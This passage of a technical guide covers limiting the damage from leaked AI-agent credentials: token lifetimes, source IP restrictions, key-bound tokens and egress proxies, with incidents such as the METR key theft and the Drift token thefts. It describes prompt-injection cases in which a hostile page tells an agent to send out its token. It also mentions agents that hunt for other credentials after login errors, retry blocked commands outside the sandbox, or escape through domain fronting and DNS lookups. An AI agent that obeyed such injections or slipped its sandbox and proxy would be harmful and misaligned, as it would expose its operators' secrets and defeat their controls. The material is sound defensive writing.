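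The newest figures, from May 2026, come from decoys made to look like AI systems. longform.social reports six cases over five days in which an attacker collected an AWS key and tested it 30 to 105 seconds later. This is a small sample from a little-known publisher, and the times exclude how long each key was exposed before the attacker collected it. They do suggest that finding a key is the slow part of a theft and that attackers use it almost immediately once they have it.

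None of these tests gives a mean that could replace *m*. Several report the fastest case, and some of the apparent attackers were harmless. A single company made almost all the attempts to use the GitHub keys in the SANS test. APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024) recorded 182 internet addresses downloading a document that contained login credentials, but only eight trying to log in with them. The quickest visitor, which belonged to a security-testing firm, tried to log in three minutes after finding the storage folder. The formula assumes that somebody eventually abuses every leaked key, which this evidence suggests is too pessimistic for keys in obscure places.

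It makes sense to calculate with several delays and see which one fits the leak. This table uses two minutes for a key leaked on GitHub, five hours for one in a package library, and three days for one in a place that attackers rarely search.

| Mean delay before abuse | 1-minute token | 15-minute token | 1-hour token | 24-hour token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 21% | 87% | 97% | over 99% |
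| 60 minutes | 0.8% | 12% | 37% | 96% |
| 5 hours | 0.2% | 2% | 9% | 79% |
| 3 days | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 15% |

If the example agent puts its repository token into a search query, the token ends up in a log that few people read, and a one-hour lifetime makes abuse unlikely. If a hostile page tells the agent to send the token to the page's author, the author probably has a program ready to use it immediately. That case is at least as bad as the top row, and even a 15-minute lifetime offers little protection.

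Keys on GitHub have a second safeguard, because GitHub scans for known types of key and AWS restricts the ones that turn up. Scanning doesn't help when a key is exposed somewhere nobody scans. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 valid keys to 14 popular services exposed on the public web, some belonging to major banks. Scanners also cannot detect a token that an agent has sent to a stranger's private server.

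### The METR key theft

A stolen key with no expiry can lead to large losses. In March 2026, an attacker stole a model key from METR and used it for three weeks, consuming free credits worth about $600,000. The key was on a researcher's personal server, which ran a web page for controlling agents. The page was built largely with AI-written code. Visitors were supposed to log in with a Google account, but the login check failed, and the page was open to the public internet for several days.

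METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching the public records of newly issued website certificates for site names that suggested an AI agent. The attacker got the model key from the agent and also added their own login key to the server so that they could return.

METR's heavy use of models helped to hide the theft, because its staff were used to strange error messages about usage limits, many of which meant nothing. Some users of its internal dashboard could not see requests that the model developer had refused for exceeding a limit. Because the credits were free, there was also no invoice or exhausted budget to alert staff. Someone eventually realised that a large rise in usage did not come from any evaluation, and METR traced it to the researcher's server.

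METR then stopped the server, replaced every credential on it and cut off the researcher's access. Its investigation found no compromise beyond that one key. METR has since tightened its rules about putting its credentials on machines it doesn't own, and its security staff now review applications before researchers put them on the public internet.

Spread evenly over 21 days, $600,000 comes to about $28,600 a day, or $1,190 an hour. A key that expired after one hour would therefore have limited the loss from a single stolen copy to about $1,190, or half that if it was stolen midway through the hour. These are averages, and a thief who knew the key was about to expire could try to spend faster. In February 2026, a stolen Google key cost three developers in Mexico about $82,314 in roughly two days, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. That is over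 $1,700 an hour, on an account that normally cost $180 a month, and these developers were not using free credits.

The objection to this calculation is that METR's attacker could return to the server. With one-hour keys, they could have logged in and copied each new key as it arrived. A short script could have copied the 504 keys needed to cover three weeks. The attacker could also have sent requests from the server itself, without copying a key.

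The objection is right about this attacker, and a one-hour key alone would probably not have stopped the theft. But it would have made the attacker dependent on the server. The key that was stolen would have worked from anywhere until METR revoked it, even if the researcher had deleted the server after a week. With hourly keys, deleting the server would have ended the theft within an hour, even if nobody had noticed it.

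Federation might also have helped by letting METR write a rule that issued tokens only to its own machines. The researcher's personal server would then have had no acceptable JWT to present. The researcher could have copied a token across by hand, but it would soon have expired. METR doesn't name the model developer, so it is unclear whether federation was available in March. Anthropic, for example, made it generally available only on 17 June, as it announced in *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026).

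A spending limit would have been the strongest protection because it works no matter how many keys the attacker copies, but METR could not set one on this key.

### Choosing a lifetime

The first thing to find out is whether the program can renew its token while a task is running. If it can, the lifetime need not depend on the length of the task, and an agent can work all night on 15-minute tokens. If it can't, because a tool reads the token once at the start and never again, the token has to outlast the whole task. These values would suit the example company:

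| Job | Credential | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Research that runs overnight | Model token, which the program renews | 15 minutes to 1 hour |
| Fixing a bug, usually about 20 minutes | Repository token for reading | 1 hour, without renewal |
| Uploading the finished code | Separate repository token, issued when the code is ready | 5 minutes |
| A three-hour test with a tool that cannot renew | Token for the test system only | 4 hours |

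The four-hour token is the weak point, so it is better to split the test into shorter runs if possible. If that is impractical, the token needs narrow permissions to compensate for its long life.

When a token expires during a task, the next request fails. An upload of ten files may stop after six, and restarting from the beginning may create duplicates. An agent may also respond to the error by looking for other credentials, as the agent in the NordLayer case did. The program's ordinary code should therefore renew the token without involving the model, and the instructions should require the agent to stop and report any login failure.

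Anthropic's libraries first try to renew a token two minutes before it expires, and if the token service does not respond, they keep using the old one. From 30 seconds before expiry, a failed attempt causes an error. An outage of about a minute and a half at the wrong moment is therefore enough to interrupt the agent. The main drawback of a shorter lifetime is that the agent faces this risk more often, about a hundred times a day with a 15-minute token compared with about 24 with a one-hour token.

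A company that writes its own renewal code should schedule renewals using the expiry time that OpenAI sends with the token. In OpenAI's example, a token issued at 12:00 with a lifetime of 3,600 seconds expires at 13:00, even if the program receives it at 12:05. A program that counts the 3,600 seconds from receipt will keep using the token for five minutes after it expires. The program should also renew somewhat before the expiry time, to allow for slow connections and clocks that disagree.

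Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, proposes much shorter lifetimes. Agents would request a separate token for each action, limited to that action and valid for 60 seconds in his example. A thief who stole a token for reading server statistics could not use it to open the database. Hartman's system is an early draft for a standard, and he gives no measurements of how it performs. It also wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from requesting the next token, as long as the request looked normal. Lifetimes this short also don't work well with some existing tools. Anthropic's libraries start renewing two minutes before expiry, so a 60-second token would be due for renewal as soon as it arrived.

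Even very short lifetimes do little against a theft that is over in minutes. A thief running up a bill does more damage the longer the key works, but copying the example company's source code might take less than a minute. On 28 November 2025, researchers at the security firm Sysdig watched an intruder who had found test credentials in a public storage folder. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports that the intruder had full control of the victim's cloud account eight minutes later. Anyone with that much control can create new credentials that still work after the first ones expire. A 15-minute token would have been enough for the whole attack, unless its permissions had been too narrow for the intruder to gain that control.

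## Restricting where a credential works

Even a short-lived token can last long enough for someone to complete a theft. A source restriction can stop the theft at the first request, because the service refuses requests from places the company has not approved. The service enforces the restriction, so the agent cannot remove it unless one of its credentials has permission to change the service's settings.

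Providers often call this rule an IP allowlist, which is easy to confuse with a proxy's allowlist. The rule limits the places from which anyone can use a credential, while a proxy's allowlist limits where the agent's traffic can go.

### Addresses and ranges

Every web request arrives with the IP address to which the service sends its reply. A thief who wants to use the company's address has to send the request through a machine or network that has that address. If the thief forged the address instead, the reply would go to the company and the connection would never open.

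The rule can list single addresses or ranges such as `203.0.113.0/24`. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, and the number after the slash is how many of them, counting from the left, must match. A range ending in /*n* contains 2^(32−n) addresses, which is one for /32, 256 for /24 and 65,536 for /16. Typing /16 instead of /24 lets in 256 times as many addresses, and the mistake may go unnoticed because the agent will still work normally.

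OpenAI's *IP allowlist* describes such a rule for a model service. OpenAI refuses requests from addresses not on the list, even if the API key is valid, and returns the error code `ip_not_authorized`. An administrator can list up to 50 addresses or ranges for the whole organisation or for one project. A project's own list replaces the organisation's list for that project, so an administrator removing an old address has to check both lists.

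OpenAI's rule covers requests to the model but not logins to the website where customers manage their accounts. Someone who took over an owner's account could log in from anywhere and switch the rule off. OpenAI offers the rule to all API customers and warns that it does not prevent every misuse of a key.

### Private cloud networks

Cloud providers can also check which private network a request came from. On AWS, a customer's private network is called a VPC (virtual private cloud), and a VPC endpoint connects it to an AWS service without using the public internet. An AWS policy can test the VPC a request travelled through (`aws:SourceVpc`) only if the request used an endpoint, and its public address (`aws:SourceIp`) only if it came over the internet.

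If the example company kept documents in AWS storage, it could refuse all requests except those from its office address or its own VPC. The central part of the policy would be:

```
"Effect": "Deny",
"Action": "s3:*",
"Condition": {
  "NotIpAddressIfExists":    {"aws:SourceIp":  "198.51.100.20/32"},
  "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {"aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-111bbb22"}
}
```

AWS applies the denial only if both conditions are true, and `IfExists` makes a condition true when the request lacks the value it checks. A request over the internet from an address outside the company meets both conditions, so AWS refuses it. A request from the office fails the first condition, and one from the company's VPC fails the second, so the denial applies to neither. A working policy also needs exceptions for AWS services, which sometimes fetch data on the customer's behalf.

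The same `IfExists` ending is dangerous in a rule that grants access. If the rule's only condition is that the address, when present, must be the office's, a thief could satisfy it by sending the request through an endpoint in their own VPC, where the address is missing.

AWS can also tie a credential to the machine that received it. AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be* explains that credentials issued to a rented machine carry its private address and the identifier of its VPC. A policy can compare these with the private address and VPC the request came from, and refuse the request if either differs. The administrator doesn't have to list the machines. AWS warns against comparing the private address alone, because many private networks use the same addresses. The policy also blocks every request that doesn't pass through a VPC endpoint, so the company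 has to set up endpoints for the services it uses or make exceptions.

Large companies may have too many VPCs to list one by one. AWS's *Use scalable controls to help prevent access from unexpected networks* describes conditions that accept any endpoint belonging to a given account or organisation, though not every AWS service supports these conditions.

### A check at login and a check on every request

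A source restriction helps against a stolen token only if the service checks the address when someone uses the token. A thief who has a valid token does not need to log in, so a service that checks the address only at login will accept the token from anywhere until it expires.

Some products leave the later check off by default. In the documentation for an older version of its API, Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, says it compares a user's address with the permitted range at login. It checks later requests only if an administrator turns on "Enforce login IP ranges on every request". Okta's *Network Restrictions for OAuth Token Endpoint* describes a gap at an earlier stage, when a program asks for a token. By default, Okta's network rules apply when a person logs in, but they apply to these token requests only if an administrator enables a separate feature.

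Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, used to have the same weakness. According to Microsoft, a thief could use a stolen access token outside the permitted location until the token was due for renewal. Some applications, including Exchange Online and SharePoint, can now report a change of IP address to Entra ID and cut off the token almost immediately.

This doesn't always work, because the login service and the application may receive different addresses when a user's traffic takes two routes. In that case, Microsoft issues a one-hour token and does not act on changes of location during that hour. A stricter setting blocks access instead. Microsoft's *Strictly enforce location policies using continuous access evaluation (preview)* recommends it only for a company that can list all its outgoing addresses and shares them with nobody.

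Outsiders have trouble confirming how well this works. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) could not observe the reports that applications send to Entra ID, so it had to infer them from the contents of tokens and from how services responded to a token after an event.

A customer can still run its own test by having an employee obtain a token at a permitted address, copy it to a computer on another network and try to use it there. A fresh login from the other network would test only the login check.

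### Giving the agent a fixed address

A source restriction works only if the outgoing address stays the same. Office computers usually have private addresses, which the router replaces with one public address when traffic leaves, a process called network address translation (NAT). The internet provider may change the public address, so the example company would need to ask for a fixed one.

If the company moves the agent to a rented machine on AWS, it can use a NAT gateway, which does the same job as the office router. Based on AWS's *NAT gateways*, the steps are:

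1. Place the agent's machine in a private subnet, a section of the VPC without a direct route to the internet.
2. Create a public NAT gateway in another subnet and attach an Elastic IP address, a fixed public address that AWS assigns to the customer.
3. Route the machine's internet traffic through the gateway.
4. Put the Elastic IP address on the list at each service that has a source restriction.

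Outsiders also can't open connections to the machine through the gateway. An egress proxy with a fixed address can replace the gateway, and requests then reach the services from the proxy's address.

OpenAI advises customers to check the outgoing address from the network where the program runs, because a gateway, VPN or proxy may have changed it. A VPN, or virtual private network, sends traffic over an encrypted link to another network, and the traffic leaves from there. A test from a developer's laptop may show a different address. The machine may also have an address in IPv6, the newer addressing system. If the agent uses that address, the rule must include it.

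### Addresses shared with other customers

A fixed address identifies the company only if nobody else sends traffic from it. Hosted agents often share addresses with the provider's other customers because they run on the provider's computers. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* lists the addresses from which Codex cloud, the hosted version of OpenAI's coding agent, connects to services such as GitHub. OpenAI says these addresses identify a network it operates, not a particular user or workspace.

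If the example company used Codex cloud and put those ranges on its list, a thief with a stolen repository token could open their own Codex account and use it to try the token from a permitted address. The thief would need to know or guess which hosted agent the company uses, which is not difficult if the company's public code mentions it.

The ranges can be large. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists two IPv4 ranges, containing 6,144 addresses in total, for outgoing requests such as calls from its models to outside tools. It also lists five retired addresses that customers should remove from their rules. A rule that still listed a retired address would accept requests from any organisation that later used it.

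Published lists can also be out of date. In 2026 a user of OpenAI's developer forum, msandersfresha, in *[bug] unpublished IP addresses*, reported eleven ranges that appeared to be sending OpenAI traffic but were missing from the official file. OpenAI's updated file, dated 8 July, covered them all. Until then, customers who allowed only the listed ranges would have blocked genuine requests, unless they added the missing ranges without confirmation that they belonged to OpenAI.

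Some suppliers instead ask customers to relax the rule. Sonar's *What should I do if I have Strict IP Restrictions?* explains that the company's software runs on AWS and connects to Salesforce from a wide range of addresses. When a customer's restriction interrupts the connection, Sonar advises relaxing it for refresh tokens only. But a refresh token can be used to obtain new access tokens, so this removes the restriction from a credential for which it is especially important.

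### The Salesloft Drift and Gainsight thefts

The best public evidence that a source restriction can stop a real theft comes from Okta. In August 2025, thieves stole tokens from Salesloft Drift, a chatbot for sales teams that connects to its customers' accounts at Salesforce and elsewhere. According to Google's investigation, described in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thieves used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts, which they then searched for passwords and cloud keys.

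Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. These included refresh tokens, so short-lived access tokens alone might not have stopped the thieves.

Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says that the attack compromised business applications at more than 700 organisations. But CyberScoop quotes Google's Larsen as saying that the company knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", so fewer may have lost data.

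Okta also used Drift. Its staff searched their logs and found attempts to open Okta's Salesforce data with a stolen Drift token. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attempts failed because they came from an unauthorised IP address. Okta compared the attempts with the signs of attack that Google had published and concluded that the same thieves had targeted it.

The rule had taken considerable work to set up. Okta required staff to connect through a VPN with its own outgoing IP addresses, and limited which addresses both people and programs could use to connect to Salesforce. It could do this for Drift because Drift had told customers which addresses it used. Okta wants to apply the same rule to all the online software it uses, but says many suppliers don't offer the option.

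Google's list of the thieves' addresses helps explain why the rule worked. Of the 20 addresses, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. One belonged to the cloud company DigitalOcean and one to AWS. None of these would be on a careful list of Drift's own addresses. But a customer that had allowed all AWS addresses because a supplier ran its software there would have accepted connections from the thieves' AWS address.

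Okta's account shows that a service can refuse a genuine stolen token because of where the request came from, even during a large theft, but not how often such a rule works. Okta is the only company in these reports to describe a blocked attempt, and nobody has counted the companies that had a similar rule and lost data anyway. The thieves also had hundreds of other targets, so they had little reason to work around one refusal. With fewer targets, they might have tried to send requests from Drift's own servers, which the rule would have accepted.

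Okta sells identity products that can restrict tokens by IP address, so it has a commercial interest in the story. Its description of the failed attempt is specific and consistent with Google's findings, but outsiders have not seen its logs.

The second theft provides much less evidence. Between 23 October and 19 November 2025, intruders got into Salesforce customers' data through another connected product, Gainsight, according to FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. Okta, a Gainsight customer, says its controls protected it, but it reports no blocked attempt this time, so the thieves may never have tried its token.

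### Restricting by country

Some services can refuse requests from outside a given country. They look up each request's IP address in a geolocation database, which infers locations from evidence such as registration records and network measurements. The database can be wrong, for example when a company registers a block of addresses in one country and uses it in another, or when an entry hasn't been updated after a block changes owners.

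Even a perfect database would not keep out someone who rents an address inside the permitted country. VPN companies and proxy sellers let customers choose a country, and cloud companies rent out machines in many countries. In its warning about the Gainsight theft, FINRA tells firms to look for traffic from named VPN and proxy services, including Mullvad, Surfshark and ProxySeller, and for unexplained activity from AWS addresses. FINRA doesn't say whether the thieves chose those services to get past country rules, but the services could have been used that way.

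A country rule can also block legitimate work. An employee who travels abroad may lose access unless they connect through the company's VPN. An agent running in the cloud may lose access too if the company restarts it in another country after a failure. The agent may then stop during an emergency, and an administrator may turn off the rule in a hurry and forget to restore it.

For an agent with a fixed address, a country rule adds almost nothing, because a rule that accepts only that address already excludes every other address in the country. AWS's reference list of network conditions covers public addresses and private networks but not the caller's country. The `aws:RequestedRegion` condition is easy to misread because it refers to the region of the AWS service that receives the request, not the caller's location.

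Country rules make more sense for staff accounts, because people use many networks and a list of exact addresses is impractical. They can filter out careless attempts from abroad, but a company should not count on them to stop a thief who has already made the effort to steal a token.

### Requests from the permitted place

A source restriction cannot stop a harmful request from the agent itself, because the request carries a valid token and comes from an allowed address. This is true whether an attacker prompted the request, as in the attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, or the agent overstepped its instructions.

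An intruder who can run commands on the agent's server can also send requests from the server's address, as the attacker in the METR theft could have done.

Other machines can share the permitted address. If the agent and the office use one router, a stolen token also works from a visitor's laptop on the office Wi-Fi. The example company can avoid this by giving the agent its own outgoing address and keeping visitors on a connection whose address is not on any allowlist. It also has to control who can use the agent's gateway or proxy, because any traffic sent through it comes from the permitted address.

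### Tokens bound to a cryptographic key

A stronger alternative is to make the token useless without a private key that the agent's program never sends. This protects the token on any network, including those where addresses change or several customers share them. Two internet standards describe how to do this for OAuth, a widely used system for giving programs limited access to accounts.

The first is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), defined in RFC 9449. The exchange works like this:

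1. The agent's program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. It asks for a token and sends the public key with a short statement signed by the private key.
3. The token service issues a token tied to a fingerprint of the public key. A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from the key.
4. For each later request, the program signs a new statement, called a proof, and sends it with the token.
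5. The receiving service checks the signature, compares the public key with the fingerprint, and checks that the proof is recent and belongs to this request.

A proof for reading a repository might contain these fields:

```
htm   GET                               the kind of request
htu   https://code.example/repos/shop   the address it is for
iat   12:04:10                          when the program signed it
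jti   7c1e...                           an identifier for this proof
ath   fUHy...                           a fingerprint of the token
```

If a page tricks the agent into sending out its token, the recipient cannot sign a new proof. Someone who also obtained a proof could repeat the same kind of request to the same address for a short time, unless the service remembers which proof identifiers it has already seen.

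RFC 8705 uses mutual TLS to restrict which connections can use an OAuth token. Normally only the server proves its identity when an encrypted connection opens. With mutual TLS, the agent's program also presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The token is tied to a fingerprint of that certificate, so the service refuses it on a connection opened with any other certificate.

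The choice between mutual TLS and DPoP affects how the company can inspect traffic. A proxy that decrypts requests opens its own connection to the service, so mutual TLS fails unless the proxy holds the agent's certificate and key. A DPoP proof travels in a header, so it can pass through such a proxy as long as the proxy doesn't change the address or the token.

Both methods fail if the thief also gets the private key. Okta recommends both methods against thefts like those at Drift and Gainsight, because a thief who takes only a supplier's tokens cannot use them on another machine. But if the supplier had stored the private keys with the tokens, the thieves could have taken both. A security chip can store the key so that programs cannot copy it.

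A key that never leaves the machine can still be misused there. A hijacked agent can have its own program make a request, and the program will sign the proof as usual. An intruder on the server can do the same if they can reach the program or the chip. Key-bound tokens therefore have the same main limit as a source restriction, although they are harder to use from a neighbouring machine with the same address.

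Both the issuer and the receiving service have to support the method. The service also has to reject any token that arrives without the proof, because otherwise a thief could use a stolen token by leaving the proof out.

### A rule for the repository token

Suppose the example company keeps its code on GitHub and has moved the agent to a cloud machine with its own NAT gateway. According to GitHub's *Managing allowed IP addresses for your organization*, only customers on the Enterprise Cloud plan can restrict access by source IP address. A company on a cheaper plan has to rely on short credential lifetimes and narrow permissions, or choose a service that includes source restrictions.

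GitHub applies one list to the whole organisation, so the company can't set a separate list for the agent's token. The list has to include every place from which staff and other programs work. With invented addresses, it might be:

```
203.0.113.10/32     the agent's NAT gateway
198.51.100.20/32    the office and the staff VPN
192.0.2.40/32       a backup connection for administrators
```

Staff who work from home have to use the VPN. Automated jobs on GitHub's build service must run on either the company's own machines or GitHub's larger machines with fixed IP addresses. GitHub's online development environment, Codespaces, will stop working for the organisation's repositories. An administrator should check these effects before turning on the rule, and a second owner should be able to change the list if the first is locked out.

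The restriction covers personal access tokens, remote-login keys and most tokens for GitHub Apps, which are programs that connect to GitHub under their own identity. But if an app is installed on a personal account instead of the organisation's, GitHub doesn't check the source of requests made with its installation tokens. The company should therefore install the agent's app on the organisation's account. GitHub already checks the source of requests made with an installation token there, and has announced the same check for requests that create one.

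The company can check each address with GitHub's built-in tool and then enable the list. After a few minutes, an employee should use the agent's token to read a private repository, once from the server and once through a phone's mobile connection. The read should succeed from the server and fail from the phone.

| Attempt to use the token | GitHub's response |
|---|---|
| A stranger finds it in a search log and tries it at home | Refuses it |
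| A thief tries it through Tor or a rented cloud machine | Refuses it |
| A thief tries it from the office Wi-Fi | Accepts it until expiry or revocation |
| A hostile page tells the agent to publish private code | Accepts it if the token has permission |
| An intruder uses it on the agent's server | Accepts it until expiry or revocation |

The list doesn't protect everything in a private repository. On GitHub's standard service, pictures attached to discussions have long web addresses that work from anywhere, so anyone with the address could still see a screenshot of the draft contract. Staff should keep such pictures out of discussions the agent can read.

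## Sending all traffic through an egress proxy

GitHub's address list controls where the example company's repository token works. It has no effect on a request to another website, so the agent could still paste the draft contract into a stranger's web form. To prevent that, the company has to control where the agent's traffic can go. An egress proxy does this by forwarding requests to approved destinations and refusing the rest.

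The proxy cannot control requests that bypass it, so much of the work is blocking other routes. Most of the remaining work is deciding which destinations to approve.

### Removing every direct route

Most programs read the proxy's address from environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. But a program can ignore the variable and connect directly, and an agent that runs shell commands can delete it.

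The first version of OpenAI's Windows sandbox for Codex relied on proxy variables, which programs can ignore. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains that it avoided the Windows firewall because changing the firewall requires administrator rights. The engineers instead set the variables to an address where nothing was listening, and arranged for dummy versions of two remote-connection programs to run in place of the real ones. This stopped a lot of ordinary traffic, but Wiesen calls it "advisory". Hostile code could easily get around it, and some harmless programs would have bypassed it by accident because they don't read the variables.

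The current version runs the agent's commands under a separate Windows user account, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. OpenAI still offers the first approach as a fallback but describes it as weaker in its documentation.

A stricter arrangement gives the agent's environment no network connection. Anthropic describes one for a container, a lightweight sandbox that shares the host machine's operating system. With Docker's `--network none` option, programs in the container cannot look up domain names or connect to other machines. An administrator runs the proxy on the host and shares a Unix socket with the container. The socket is a local connection point that appears as a file and leads only to the proxy.

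OpenShell, a sandbox from NVIDIA, blocks connections that bypass the proxy, using a different method in each environment. Docker containers get no networking, virtual machines get no network device, and Kubernetes (a system for running many containers) gets a policy that permits only one protected channel. In all three, a program that ignores the proxy variables still cannot connect directly.

The block has to cover more than web traffic. A proxy that handles only web requests does not stop a program from connecting to a file server over another protocol. Docker's *Network policies* describes sandboxes that block all other outside connections.

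The example company can run the agent in a container without a network and put the proxy on the same rented machine, outside the container. The machine keeps its route through the NAT gateway, so requests still reach GitHub from the address on its list.

If the company puts the proxy on a second machine instead, it has to remove the agent machine's own route to the gateway for both IPv4 and IPv6. On AWS, it also has to handle DNS lookups separately, because security groups, the usual firewall rules for a machine, don't filter lookups sent to Amazon's own DNS server.

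### Placing the proxy outside the sandbox

An agent that can run commands in the same environment as the proxy might stop it, edit its allowlist or read its keys. Claude Code therefore runs its proxy outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a Unix socket connected to that proxy.

Anthropic adds that network isolation needs file isolation to work, because an agent that can change system files may be able to give itself network access. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from editing its settings files, but an administrator can still weaken the isolation by accident. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives the example of sharing Docker's control socket with the sandbox, which in effect gives the sandbox control of the host machine.

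The sandbox also has to cover the right programs. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and any programs they start, but its web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex's network rules for local commands don't cover browser tools, app connectors or Model Context Protocol servers.

In the example company's logged trial, the agent's own software sent 62 kB to its maker. A sandbox that covers only shell commands would not have caught that upload, so the company should run the whole agent program inside the container, along with any tool servers it starts.

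### Refusing by default and adding destinations

A proxy can either block destinations on a list of bad ones or allow only destinations on a list of good ones. Blocking bad destinations fails against a hostile page because its author can register a new domain in minutes.

Large AI companies have moved towards the second approach for their own systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reported that the company had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a security effort that began in April. Anthropic doesn't list the exceptions or explain how it enforces the rule, so outsiders can't judge how strict it is. After a misconfigured test environment gave its models internet access, Anthropic also asked outside evaluators to allow connections only to the model service during cybersecurity tests, unless a test needs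 the internet.

Codex also starts with the network off. But according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, turning on the network and turning on the proxy are separate settings, which makes one mistake easy:

| Network access for commands | Proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off or on | No outside connections |
| On | Off | Unrestricted direct connections |
| On | On | Only destinations that the rules allow |

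The middle row of the table applies when an administrator turns on network access without writing any proxy settings. When the proxy is on but has no rules, Codex blocks every outside destination.

In a Codex rule, `example.com` matches only that host, `*.example.com` matches its subdomains, such as `api.example.com`, and `**.example.com` matches both. A single `*` allows every public host. Deny rules always override allow rules.

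Claude Code allows no domains in advance and asks the user the first time a command needs a new one. This works while a developer is watching, but nobody can answer during an overnight job. An administrator can use the setting `allowManagedDomainsOnly` to restrict Claude Code to a centrally managed list of domains, and it then refuses all others without asking.

In a May account of how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI (2026) describes a policy that allows expected destinations, blocks known unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The sample configuration allows OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login page, and blocks pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text.

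The example company can write its first allowlist from the logged trial. The list includes the model company and the search service because the agent can't work without them. The example company should leave out the software maker's statistics address unless someone can explain the upload and show that the agent needs it.

Some necessary destinations will be missing from the list because the trial didn't include every kind of job. NVIDIA recommends starting with a minimal list and using the log of refused requests to find the gaps. Someone has to check each refused destination as carefully as those from the trial.

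The allowlist doesn't suit the pages that the agent chooses to read, such as the one about contract penalties. The agent can read stored copies of these pages instead. By default, Codex's search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, without opening the live page. The page's author then receives no request from the agent, so they can't read a secret placed in the request's web address. OpenAI still receives the search query, and a stored page can still contain a prompt injection.

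### Controlling name lookups

A program that uses a web proxy normally sends it the site's name, and the proxy looks up the address. The agent's environment then doesn't need to look up addresses itself, so the company can turn off lookups there.

The proxy should check the requested domain name against the allowlist before looking it up in DNS, because the lookup alone can carry a secret to the domain's owner.

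Some filtering tools leave this route open. *httpjail*, by the software developer Willison, describes an experimental tool that intercepts an agent's web traffic and blocks almost everything else, but permits all name lookups by default. A company that kept this default could leak secrets through lookups even with a strict web allowlist.

An attacker can also use DNS lookups to reach the company's internal systems. A domain's owner controls which address its name leads to, and can switch it from a public address to a private one inside the company's network. Through this technique, called DNS rebinding, a request to an approved domain could reach an internal database. Codex looks up each name before allowing a request, and blocks the request if the lookup fails or returns a non-public address.

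OpenAI says this check reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the DNS answer could change between the check and the connection. To prevent that, the proxy would have to connect to the exact address it checked. OpenAI advises anyone worried about hostile name servers to add a control at a lower level of the network.

### Logging every decision

The proxy should record what it allowed as well as what it refused. A leak through an approved service never appears as a refusal. An extract from the example company's log might look like this:

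```
time      job  destination              sent    decision
09:14:02  417  api.model.example      184 kB    allowed
09:14:11  417  contract-tips.example    0 kB    waiting for approval
09:14:12  417  paste.example            0 kB    refused, not on list
09:15:40  417  code.example          5,200 kB   allowed
```

The third line is suspicious because the agent has no reason to visit a text-sharing site to answer a question about contract penalties. The fourth may be more serious because the proxy allowed the request, and a research job shouldn't upload five megabytes to the code host. An employee can use the job number to compare the traffic with what the staff asked for.

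According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, an unofficial guide by Vaughan (2026), Codex's proxy logs each decision. Codex can also export these decisions to a company's monitoring system, along with user requests, approvals and tool results, but this is off by default. At OpenAI, when a security alert goes off, a second AI agent reads these records and gives its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the alert reflects normal work, an honest mistake or something worse.

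The log should be on a machine the agent can't reach, so that a hijacked agent can't edit it. Someone also has to be responsible for reading the log and stopping the agent.

### Stopping the agent if the proxy fails

If the proxy crashes, the agent's requests should fail. If the system sends them directly instead, the agent keeps working without the proxy's protection, and people may not notice. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, says that outgoing connections from its sandboxes fail if the customer's proxy is unreachable. Requests from the container without a network also fail, because they have no other route.

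By default, if Claude Code can't start its sandbox, for example because a required package is missing, it shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code refuse to start instead. Codex refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the chosen policy.

When a command fails because of Claude Code's sandbox, the model may retry it outside the sandbox, which normally requires the user's approval. Administrators can disable these retries with `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false`. Even then, developers can add programs to a list of commands that run outside the sandbox, and Anthropic offers no central setting to prevent that. Running all of Claude Code in a container avoids the problem because programs on that list still run inside the container.

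For the example company, an ordinary script outside the container should check the proxy every few seconds and end the agent's session if the proxy stops responding. If the agent kept running, it would get repeated connection errors and might look for another way to finish the job.

### Reading only the hostname

Web connections normally use an encryption protocol called TLS. To open one through a proxy, the agent's program first sends a short unencrypted request such as this:

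```
CONNECT code.example:443
```

The proxy checks the hostname, connects to the site and then passes encrypted data back and forth. It can record the hostname, the time and the amount of data, but it can't read the rest of the web address, the headers or the body. Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way.

A rule based on hostnames can therefore only allow or block GitHub as a whole, so the company can't use one to allow its own repositories and block a stranger's.

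The check also relies on a name that the agent's program supplies. Many unrelated websites share a delivery network. In a technique called domain fronting, a program names an approved site when it opens the connection and a different site on the same network inside the encrypted request. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could use this or a similar technique to reach hosts that aren't on the allowlist. Whether it works depends on the delivery network.

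### Decrypting the traffic

A proxy can read everything if it decrypts the traffic. To do this it needs its own certificate authority, which is a key that signs certificates together with a public certificate that lets programs check the signatures. An administrator installs the public certificate in the agent's environment. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI MITM Hooks*, describes how Codex handles a request:

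1. The agent's program asks the proxy to connect to a site.
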